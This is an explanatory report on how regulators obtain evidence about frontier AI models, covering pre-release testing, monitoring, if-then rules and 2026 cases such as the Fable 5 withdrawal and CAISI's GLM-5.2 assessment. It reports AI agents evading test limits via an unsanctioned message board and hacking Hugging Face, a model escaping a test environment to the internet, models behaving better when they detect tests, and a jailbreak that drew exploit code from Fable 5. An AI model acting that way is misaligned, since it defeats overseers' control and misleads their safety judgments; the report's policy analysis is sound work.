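# Scientific Evidence in AI Regulation: Testing, Research Access and Monitoring After Release

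## What regulators need to know and who holds the information

Evidence-based AI regulation means basing decisions about AI models on test results, usage data, incident records and research. Governments need this evidence to decide whether to restrict a model and how. The companies that build the models hold most of it, so a large part of the work is obtaining and checking it.

The models discussed here are general-purpose. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review for governments, uses the term for AI that can perform many different tasks, such as writing text and computer code, producing images or operating a computer. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. The developer is the company that trains a model and decides on its release. Release means making the model available to users outside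 that company. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or whether safeguards can stop it. Developers run evaluations, as do outside evaluators by arrangement with the developer. Independent researchers study released models without any such arrangement. A regulator is a public authority that sets rules for developers or advises the ministers who do.

### A model that may help with cyberattacks

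Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in four weeks. During training, its staff noticed that the model had become good at finding flaws in software, a skill that could help a bank repair its systems or a criminal break into them. The staff trained the model to refuse requests for help with attacks and added a filter that stops suspicious conversations. The developer sends the regulator a ten-page summary and says it considers the release safe.

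The worry behind the case is real. Bengio and colleagues report that in one competition an AI agent (a system that acts with little human oversight) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. It is still uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it, so the regulator cannot settle the matter from general knowledge. It needs information about this particular model, and different parties hold that information.

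| Question | In the invented case | Who holds most of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Can it break into a defended network, or does it only find simple flaws? | The developer, from its own evaluations; outside evaluators, if the developer lets them in |
| Do the safeguards work? | Can a determined user get past the refusals and the filter? | The developer, which knows their design and their failures; independent researchers, after release |
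| Who uses it, and for what? | Are the users mostly security teams, or have criminals opened accounts? | The developer, for its own service; companies that build products on the model, for theirs |
| What harm follows? | Have break-ins become more frequent or more costly? | Victims, security firms, insurers and police, each with a part |

Assessing capability also requires a comparison, because decisions usually depend on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already make possible. If a free scanning program finds the same flaws, the invented model adds little risk, however alarming its test score looks. The developer can produce the score, but the comparison requires someone who knows what attackers use today, who may well work at a government security agency or a security firm.

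Information about use and harm is even more scattered. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of information after release: data on how others integrate and use the model, data on use within particular applications, and data on impacts and incidents. A developer can see requests to its own service, and a company that builds a product on the model can see what its customers do with that product. If an attacker uses the model to help take down a hospital's network, neither company will necessarily hear about the outage, and the hospital may never learn that a model was involved. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run it on their own machines, and the developer can no longer see most of its use.

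In July 2026, several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee of the British House of Commons, sent the minister for AI a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). Onwurah asked what reporting requirements cover such incidents, how confident the government is that developers' evaluations before release are robust enough, and whether voluntary commitments still suffice. The government can look up its own reporting rules, but it needs information from developers to judge their evaluations.

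### The information gap

Bengio and colleagues write that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how their models performed on internal evaluations, but keep much of this to themselves. Developers have some legitimate reasons for secrecy, since it protects intellectual property and can make a model harder to attack. It can also hide bad practice, such as training on data without a licence. Outsiders cannot build a comparable model to study instead, because a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

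The information gap is widest for models that a developer uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. The difficulty is partly circular, because a law may apply only above a certain amount of training computation, or only to certain capabilities or uses, and the regulator has no authority to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. New York partly remedies this by requiring large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has no equivalent register and relies on regulators to identify the companies it covers.

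*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly measurement, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose publicly. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The two averages are hard to compare because the team changed the indicators and scored some companies for the first time. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14, which the new indicators might explain but the added companies cannot. The pattern within the 2025 scores is more useful to a regulator than the fall. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, use after release and the effects of that use. They published many evaluation results, but often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions,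 and a model trained on those questions can score well without having the ability being tested.

A legal duty to report only partly closes the gap. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep risk assessments and technical documentation up to date. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that periodic reports can generally satisfy this duty but may not let a regulator follow what AI agents do in practice. Problems that begin after one report may not reach the regulator until the next.

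Governments also hold information that everybody else lacks. A US executive order of June 2026, EO 14409, set up a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities. Participating developers give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the order contains no public definition of that term. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. An outsider therefore could not tell whether the invented model would qualify for a government test.

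### Who does the asking

In the United States the main civilian testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), known until 2026 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a version of an Associated Press story from November 2026, describes the centre as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), from the same story, adds that its officials had recently been asked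 to report informally to a White House office.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body dating from November 2023, tests frontier models and advises on their risks. It has no legal power to demand a model, and it says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not wish to mandate requirements for developers. Its access to models therefore depends on goodwill and on other governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, recount press reports that in autumn 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. In the invented case, where four weeks remain, an interruption of that length would take up more than half of the testing time.

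The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act, which is binding law. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February briefing, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. Private evaluators work alongside these public bodies. A prominent one is METR, a research nonprofit known for measuring the length of tasks that models can complete on their own. Like other outside evaluators, METR needs a developer's agreement to test a model before release.

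### Tests before release and data after release

If the developer cooperates fully and UK AISI gets its four weeks, its testers can check whether the model can break into a practice network. They can also spend days trying to persuade it to do what it has refused to do. But they cannot observe what has not happened yet, such as how many criminals will try the same thing, which products other companies will build on the model, or whether banks will fix their systems faster than attackers find the flaws.

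*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a CAISI report that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, explains why testing has to continue after release. Most evaluations before release take place in controlled settings, which lack the variety of real use. A model may also respond differently to the same input each time, so a limited number of trials can miss a rare failure. The report gives monitoring after release three purposes: to confirm that a system works reliably in real conditions, to track unforeseen outputs, and to find unexpected consequences of using it in new settings. It sorts the work into six categories. The most pressing for the invented model is whether the system is secure against attacks and misuse. The others cover whether it still works as intended, provides a consistent service, is transparent to people and of high quality,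 complies with the rules, and promotes human flourishing.

Models with similar test scores can behave differently. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models adjusted to sound warm and empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use, and may behave better in tests.

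Data collected after release records only what users have tried, so it cannot reveal a dangerous ability that nobody has yet drawn out of the model. If the first month passes without incident, the safeguards may be working, or capable attackers may not have taken an interest. When the data does show harm, somebody has already suffered it. A regulator therefore needs both tests and monitoring, even when the test results are good.

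### The evidence dilemma

The regulator still has to decide before the evidence is complete. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A regulator that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Acting early and waiting for evidence both carry risks. Several governments acted early by tying duties to the amount of computation used to train a model, reasoning that bigger training runs produce more dangerous models. Developers then found ways to improve performance by using more computation when the model answers a question, and a threshold based on training alone may miss that improvement. A regulator that waits for proof of harm may have nothing left to restrict, because nobody can recall a model's weights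 once the developer has published them.

A regulator that waits can also lose its chance to act, even when the developer keeps the weights private. The AI Security Institute found that two recent models with public weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag holds for the invented model, restricting access to it would give defenders perhaps half a year to repair their software. A year-long inquiry would finish after the ability had spread. Acting on a false alarm would also do harm, because the banks would go without a tool that finds flaws in their software.

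People disagree about how much evidence AI regulation should require, and demanding evidence can become a way of stalling. In an interview in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University noted that people have used calls for evidence to block regulation in other fields. To ease this problem, he and 19 co-authors had just proposed in the journal *Science*, in July 2025, that governments use policy to produce the missing evidence sooner. Their paper combined several mechanisms in one programme.

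- **Evaluation before release:** encourage developers to test their models and to let trusted outsiders test them, and publish the conditions, such as the time and access the testers had.
- **Disclosure:** require major AI companies to tell governments, and especially the public, more about their safety practices.
- **Monitoring after release:** track harms, and settle who must report what, and to whom.
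- **Independent research:** protect good-faith researchers from legal action if they follow rules of conduct and disclose flaws responsibly.
- **Defences outside the model:** strengthen protections with good evidence behind them, such as software security, which help whether or not the attacker uses AI.
- **Scientific consensus:** create processes through which experts can establish where they agree and what remains uncertain.

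The programme's strength is that its mechanisms compensate for one another's weaknesses. Independent researchers can probe safeguards that a developer tested badly, and better software security limits the damage if everyone misjudged the model. The co-authors also endorse agreeing in advance which evidence should trigger which response, but they leave those rules to later research, so a regulator could adopt all six recommendations and still not know how to respond to a worrying test result.

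### From question to decision

For that reason, before anyone tests the model, the regulator in the invented case should write down its choices (accept the release, ask for conditions or ask for a delay) and the findings that would justify each. If it waits until after the tests, everyone involved will be tempted to adjust the standard to suit the results.

Next, before release, the regulator and the developer agree on which records to keep afterward, how long to keep them, and who must be told about an incident. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about failures and exposure (which includes how much people use a system) may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the beginning. Without usage figures, a regulator can't tell whether ten reported break-ins represent a high rate or a negligible one.

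Government testers and outside evaluators then get the access the question requires and begin testing. The regulator judges how far their results support a conclusion about real attacks. An audit or an assessment inside the company checks whether staff follow the safety procedures described in the ten-page summary. Based on these findings, the regulator makes a first decision and sets a date to review it.

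If the release goes ahead, independent researchers test the safeguards, companies and victims report incidents, and the regulator measures use and effects. Reviewers assess the findings alongside other research and present them to officials and the public. By the review date, the regulator can compare what happened with what the tests led it to expect, and keep, tighten or lift the conditions.

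## Deciding in advance what evidence would justify action

An if-then rule sets out, before the tests begin, which finding would lead to which measure. To write one, the regulator has to decide how strong the evidence must be. Otherwise, two officials could reach opposite decisions from the same test report. In the invented case of the cyber model, one official might ask for a delay as soon as a tester gets past the safeguards once, while another might want proof that the model can break into a defended network.

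### How much proof to ask for

In their 2025 *Science* paper, Rishi Bommasani and his colleagues argue that AI policy should rest on evidence that is credible and actionable. Fields differ in what they accept as credible. Health policy relies on randomised trials and observational data and has a formal system for grading them, while economic policy also accepts theoretical forecasts. AI policy has barely begun to settle its own norms. Evidence is actionable if it helps a government choose a measure, so they recommend focusing on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing technology already poses. If people can already find instructions for making a biological weapon through a search engine, controlling who can buy the materials may do more good than restricting a model.

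Bommasani and 16 others said in a 2024 article that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy" (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). The case for this is that such policy is expensive and hard to withdraw. A government that misjudges the danger may be stuck for years with a costly policy that doesn't address the real one.

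Others would require stronger evidence before acting, and Casper and colleagues quote several of them. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems. So far, he says, the discussion rests on research questions and hypotheticals. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities), because there are no past cases against which to calibrate a forecast. If they are right, a policy based on such an estimate rests on a guess, and a different guess would support the opposite policy. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also appealed to empirical evidence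 when he vetoed the state's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harm from advanced models.

Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but they object that the existing evidence about AI is a skewed sample, so some real risks will never meet a high standard of proof. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft patched the problem and never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study what they can measure. It is fairly easy to train a model not to make openly harmful statements about a group of people, and to check the result, but subtler prejudice survives the training and is harder to find. Unprecedented disasters also can't appear in the data before they happen. The space shuttle *Challenger*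 had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that record made it easier for engineers to neglect the warnings.

The remaining biases come from who does the research. AI researchers work mostly in a few countries and may overlook, for example, discrimination by caste. One team examined the values expressed in 100 influential machine-learning papers and found far more about performance than about users' rights or ethics. Many academics in the field have also taken money from large technology companies or worked for them.

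In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print these passages alongside one from the Lofgren letter, with the subjects blacked out, and invite readers to guess which is which. S. J. Green, a head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run the company's campaign of delay, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

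The tobacco and fossil fuel cases show that an industry can use calls for evidence to stall, but not how often such calls are mistaken. Both dangers turned out to be real, and a fair count would also include alarms that proved false. Bommasani and the *Science* co-authors cite the same two industries and add that fossil fuel companies' internal reports had anticipated severe harm. Some of the missing evidence was therefore in company files, and a duty to disclose it would have helped whatever standard of proof the government applied.

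### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring printed nutrition facts is process regulation. Poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a good reason to require the label now, because the label costs little and gives people information they lacked.

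They propose 15 goals, all of them process rules. Nine would make developers put things on paper:

- register frontier models with the government
- describe each model's intended uses and basic facts such as its scale
- assess its risks internally and report the results
- have an independent body assess them too
- set out plans for reducing the risks
- report on use and effects after release
- document security measures
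- document computing power
- document shutdown procedures

Two more goals are meant to keep the documentation from becoming a formality. Authorities would see the full documents, the public would see a redacted version, and courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its peers. The last four goals are government AI institutes, labels on AI-generated content, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

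The duty to document matters because companies otherwise have a reason not to write dangers down. Lawyers routinely warn that an engineer's email about a possible defect can lose the company a later trial. If every developer has to keep such records, writing nothing is no longer the safe option, and a developer with few records looks careless next to its competitors. According to Casper and colleagues, in February 2025 the EU fully met nine of the 15 goals, while the United Kingdom and the United States each met one, by having an AI institute. No government on their list had given courts the power to compare documents.

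Developers may object that this is a heavy burden, or that the information will lead to harsher rules later. Casper and his co-authors answer that leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding items, such as risk assessments. They concede that harsher rules could follow, but argue that if facts persuade a legislature to act, evidence-based policy has worked as intended. The first answer is weaker for a small developer that has promised nothing, which is a reason to limit the duties to frontier models.

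The two camps largely agree on this point. Most of the recommendations in the *Science* paper, which Narayanan co-wrote, would also produce evidence. Even Casado's condition that governments first understand the marginal risk requires somebody to measure it. A regulator can therefore introduce rules that produce evidence while the argument about restrictions continues.

### Choosing what to compare the risk with

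A regulator that uses marginal risk as its test has to fix the point of comparison, because the result depends on it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of someone tricking a model into finding Log4Shell, a critical software flaw from 2021. This would have been serious in December 2021 if no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour gives an attacker nothing new.

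A moving baseline can also hide a growing danger. If ten models come out in turn, each slightly more useful to attackers than the one before, every developer can truthfully report that its model adds little to what is already on the market, even though attackers have gained a great deal by the tenth release. When deciding whether to restrict a single model, the regulator should still compare it with the tools attackers can get today, since restricting it won't take those away. But when setting rules for the whole industry, it should compare what attackers can do with the current models to what they could do before any of them existed.

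### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and any regulator's real numbers will be much less precise. A model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, meaning it would cause serious harm if the developer released it without restrictions. The harm would be a loss of 1,000, in whatever unit the regulator prefers. Restricting the model would cause a loss of 15, mostly in forgone benefits, and would prevent the harm completely.

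Without a test, accepting the release has an expected loss of 2% of 1,000, or 20. Restricting it has a loss of 15, so the regulator should restrict. Restriction has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of danger is above 1.5%, which is 15 divided by 1,000.

Now suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Of 1,000 such models, 20 are dangerous. The test flags 16 of them and misses four, and it also flags 98 of the 980 safe ones. Of the 114 models with a positive result, 16 are dangerous, so a positive result raises the chance of danger from 2% to about 14%. Of the 886 with a negative result, four are dangerous, or about 0.45%. The regulator should restrict after a positive result and accept the release after a negative one.

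This policy means a loss of 15 in 11.4% of cases, an average of 1.7, and a loss of 1,000 in the 0.4% of cases where the test misses a dangerous model, an average of 4. The expected loss falls from 15 to about 5.7, so the test is worth up to 9.3, from which the regulator should subtract the loss caused by any delay. If delaying a useful model would cause a loss of 10, the regulator does better to restrict without testing.

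The test is also worthless if neither result would change the decision. Each row below changes one input and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Best choice without the test | Expected cost of following the test | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restrict, at a cost of 15 | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| Restriction costs 4 | Restrict, at a cost of 4 | 4.5 | Nothing |
| Restriction costs 150 | Accept, at a cost of 20 | 21.1 | Nothing |
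| Chance of danger is 0.1% | Accept, at a cost of 1 | 1.7 | Nothing |
| Chance of danger is 10% | Restrict, at a cost of 15 | 22.6 | Nothing |
| Test catches only 30% of dangerous models | Restrict, at a cost of 15 | 15.6 | Nothing |
| Loss is 5,000 | Restrict, at a cost of 15 | 21.7 | Nothing |

In the last row, the regulator would restrict the model whatever the test result, even though more is at stake. With a possible loss of 5,000, the 0.45% chance of danger that remains after a negative result carries a larger expected loss than restriction does. For the result to change the decision, the regulator would need a test that misses fewer dangerous models.

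The example also assumes that restriction removes all of the harm. If attackers can switch to a similar model, so that restriction removes only a tenth of the harm, then even a positive result would not justify restriction, because it would prevent an expected loss of 14 at a cost of 15. This is a strong reason to ask for the marginal risk, as Casado does.

The arithmetic also partly addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. With the other inputs as given, the test is useful whenever the chance of danger is between about 0.2% and 6.4%. An official who puts the chance at 0.5% and another who puts it at 5% would disagree about restricting an untested model, but both should want the test and follow its result. This doesn't help if nobody can estimate the chance even roughly, and regulators seldom know the error rates of real tests as well as this example assumes.

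### If-then rules

Governments already use if-then rules in fiscal, climate and disaster policy. Bommasani and co-authors point out in *Science* that such rules let people who disagree about when a danger will appear work together on what to do if it does.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety rules, sets a Critical threshold for cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes how the company applied it to a new model. In tests involving the web browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. It still strengthened the safeguards and planned a phased release, reasoning that thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. If a rule specifies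 what to do only when a model crosses a threshold, decisions about models that fall short of it are left to judgement.

A regulator can write rules for evidence on either side of the threshold. For the hypothetical cyber model, with its four weeks, the rules might read as follows.

- If testers get the model to break into the practice network with its safeguards on, in at least two of 20 attempts, and no model already on the market can do the same, the regulator asks for a delay until the developer has fixed the safeguards and passed a retest.
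- If testers succeed only with the safeguards off, the regulator asks the developer to release the model to vetted security teams first and reviews the limit after 60 days.
- If the model finds only flaws that free scanners also find, the regulator accepts the release.
- If testers cannot finish in time, the regulator asks for another two weeks, once.

People can dispute the numbers until testing begins. The rules should also name the official who decides and allow exceptions if the official gives written reasons. Otherwise, testers will have no rule to invoke if they find something alarming that nobody foresaw.

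### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced a frontier model off the market without a published rule on what evidence would justify doing so. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work, and Fable 5, which had stronger ones, went to the public. On the evening of 12 June the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either version, inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

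Lutnick cited law in the letter but hardly any facts. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), he relied on a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security. He also invoked a power to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. A Bloomberg report in News Times (2026) adds that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

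The evidence behind the order seems to have been a report from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, Anthropic complained that officials had so far presented their evidence only verbally.

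Officials and people close to them gave different reasons for the order.

- David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to reach Mythos's cyber abilities through Fable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) relays this account.
- An unnamed official told Axios, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security.
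- A source told the news site Semafor that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of having gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware.
- Jeffrey Kessler, whose bureau at the Commerce Department runs export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre, as the place where such assessments happen, and said that no review by other agencies had taken place or was necessary.

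Each reason requires different proof and a different remedy. A better filter resolves Sacks's complaint, but it does not help a government that needs time to secure its own systems, and it would not undo a theft that had already happened.

Anthropic argued that its model added little marginal risk. It reports that, in its own tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and saw a copy of Amazon's findings, said the prompts supported defensive work. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter backing the company. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set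 out in statute. It argued that if officials held every developer to the standard they had applied to Anthropic, no one could release a new frontier model.

The comparison with other models is the best public evidence in the case, and it favours Anthropic. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an interest in getting its product back on sale. The comparison also covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it cannot rule out that a more skilled attacker could have got further with the same trick. CAISI could have settled much of this by publishing its own comparison.

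The government's best argument is that it could lift a restriction within weeks, whereas nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid. If Sacks's account is right, officials had also tried a request first. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before release (Freifeld, 2026). Officials could also have foreseen the trigger, because Anthropic had said at the launch that perfect protection against jailbreaks was probably impossible. They could have decided before 9 June how bad a jailbreak would have to be to justify action.

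No such threshold was public. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal authority plausible but calls the order a "standardless export letter". On 18 June, in a letter from the office of Representative Sam Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for the missing standard. They asked which tests the decision was based on, whether other public models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what would get the order lifted and who would decide. Any regulator could use those questions to check its own if-then rules.

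The lack of a threshold also made the motive for the decision hard to judge. Earlier in the year the government had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the decision. With a published rule and a test result, outsiders could have checked the decision against them without taking anyone's word about motives.

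On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. The company says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If they thought this of the old safeguards, the case for the original order looks weaker. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks" in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration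 lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Another developer could not tell from this whether he withdrew them because of the filter or because of Anthropic's promises.

Anthropic drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 to 4 and combines four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could find it. If the first score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as harmless. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but never lower it, a sensible protection against commercial pressure. A government could assign a regulatory action to each level, but it would need its own testers to do the scoring because developers have an interest in a low first score.

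### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It released the model only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and had shared their names with officials. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) relays a report that two White House offices had raised concerns and that the administration would approve customers case by case. Officials reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to find the threats before hostile users could get the model. The criteria for approving a customer were unclear.

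The published threshold in this case was OpenAI's own, and the company said the model had not crossed it. OpenAI presented the phased release partly as its own precaution. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the same day that the company had been planning an open launch and changed course because the government asked, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July.

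OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, and the president's executive order of 2 June states that it creates no licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress argues that the order against Anthropic two weeks earlier had made such requests hard to refuse. Kessler's testimony in July supports that reading. S&P Global reports that when asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

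## Government testing before release

A regulator with an if-then rule still needs somebody to run the test. A government body that does this before release needs the right to access the model, a version to test and enough time. It also has to choose which dangers to look for and, afterwards, decide who sees the results. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union handle these steps differently, and events in 2026 showed several ways government testing can fail.

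### The steps of a test

The right to test comes from either a law or the developer's consent, and American civilian testing has relied on consent. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. A regulator drafting such an agreement should settle early whether it may publish its findings and what happens if the developer moves up the release date, because it will have little bargaining power in the last week before a launch.

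The developer then gives the testers access to the model, for example through an account on its servers. For the hypothetical cyber model, the testers need a version with the filter on, to see what an ordinary customer could do, and another with it off, to see what an attacker could do after getting past the filter. They should record exactly which version they received, because a developer that continues training the model will release a version they haven't tested.

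Four weeks is too short to test for every danger, so the regulator has to choose which ones to test for. In the hypothetical case, the choice is easy because the developer's staff noticed the model's cyber skill. But a model that passes a cyber test may still help somebody make a biological weapon, so the final report should list the risks that nobody tested.

Testers can begin with automated question sets, which cost little to run, and move on to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent on a practice network. Human testers also try to persuade the model to do things it would normally refuse. Testing can itself cause an incident. UK AISI has published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during one of its routine cyber evaluations, and in October 2026 it described security changes to its testing environment and the work that remained. In a letter to the commerce secretary,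 Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) says that in August the Chinese model Kimi K3 escaped a test environment and reached the open internet. The practice network therefore needs to be sealed off, and someone with the power to stop the test needs to watch it.

The developer should see the test results first. It can point out errors, such as a low score caused by a wrongly configured model, and start repairing the safeguards. It also has an interest in a milder report, but the regulator can limit its influence by letting it correct facts but not conclusions, and by recording each change the developer requests.

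Officials use their version of the report to decide about the release, so they need to know which of the agreed thresholds the model crossed and where the tests were inconclusive. The public version can leave out working attack code and the exact test questions. It should still include the tests' design, scores and limitations, because without them nobody outside government can tell whether the decision followed from the evidence.

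### CAISI's test of GLM-5.2

In July 2026, the US testing centre, then still called CAISI, published a full account of one such evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The centre tested this Chinese model after its developer had released the weights on 16 June, but a test before release could use the same methods.

CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran the model on its own servers. To check that it had set the model up properly, it first reproduced two of the developer's published scores. It then compared GLM-5.2 with American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. For the capability tests, it used versions of those three models without system-level safeguards, such as filters, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

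One of the cyber tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of milestones it reaches, from crashing the program to taking control of it. CTF-Archive consists of hacking puzzles. The other two tests in the table measure software engineering.

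| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public problems) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| PortBench (CAISI's unpublished problems) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with public weights when it was released, and that its cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February.

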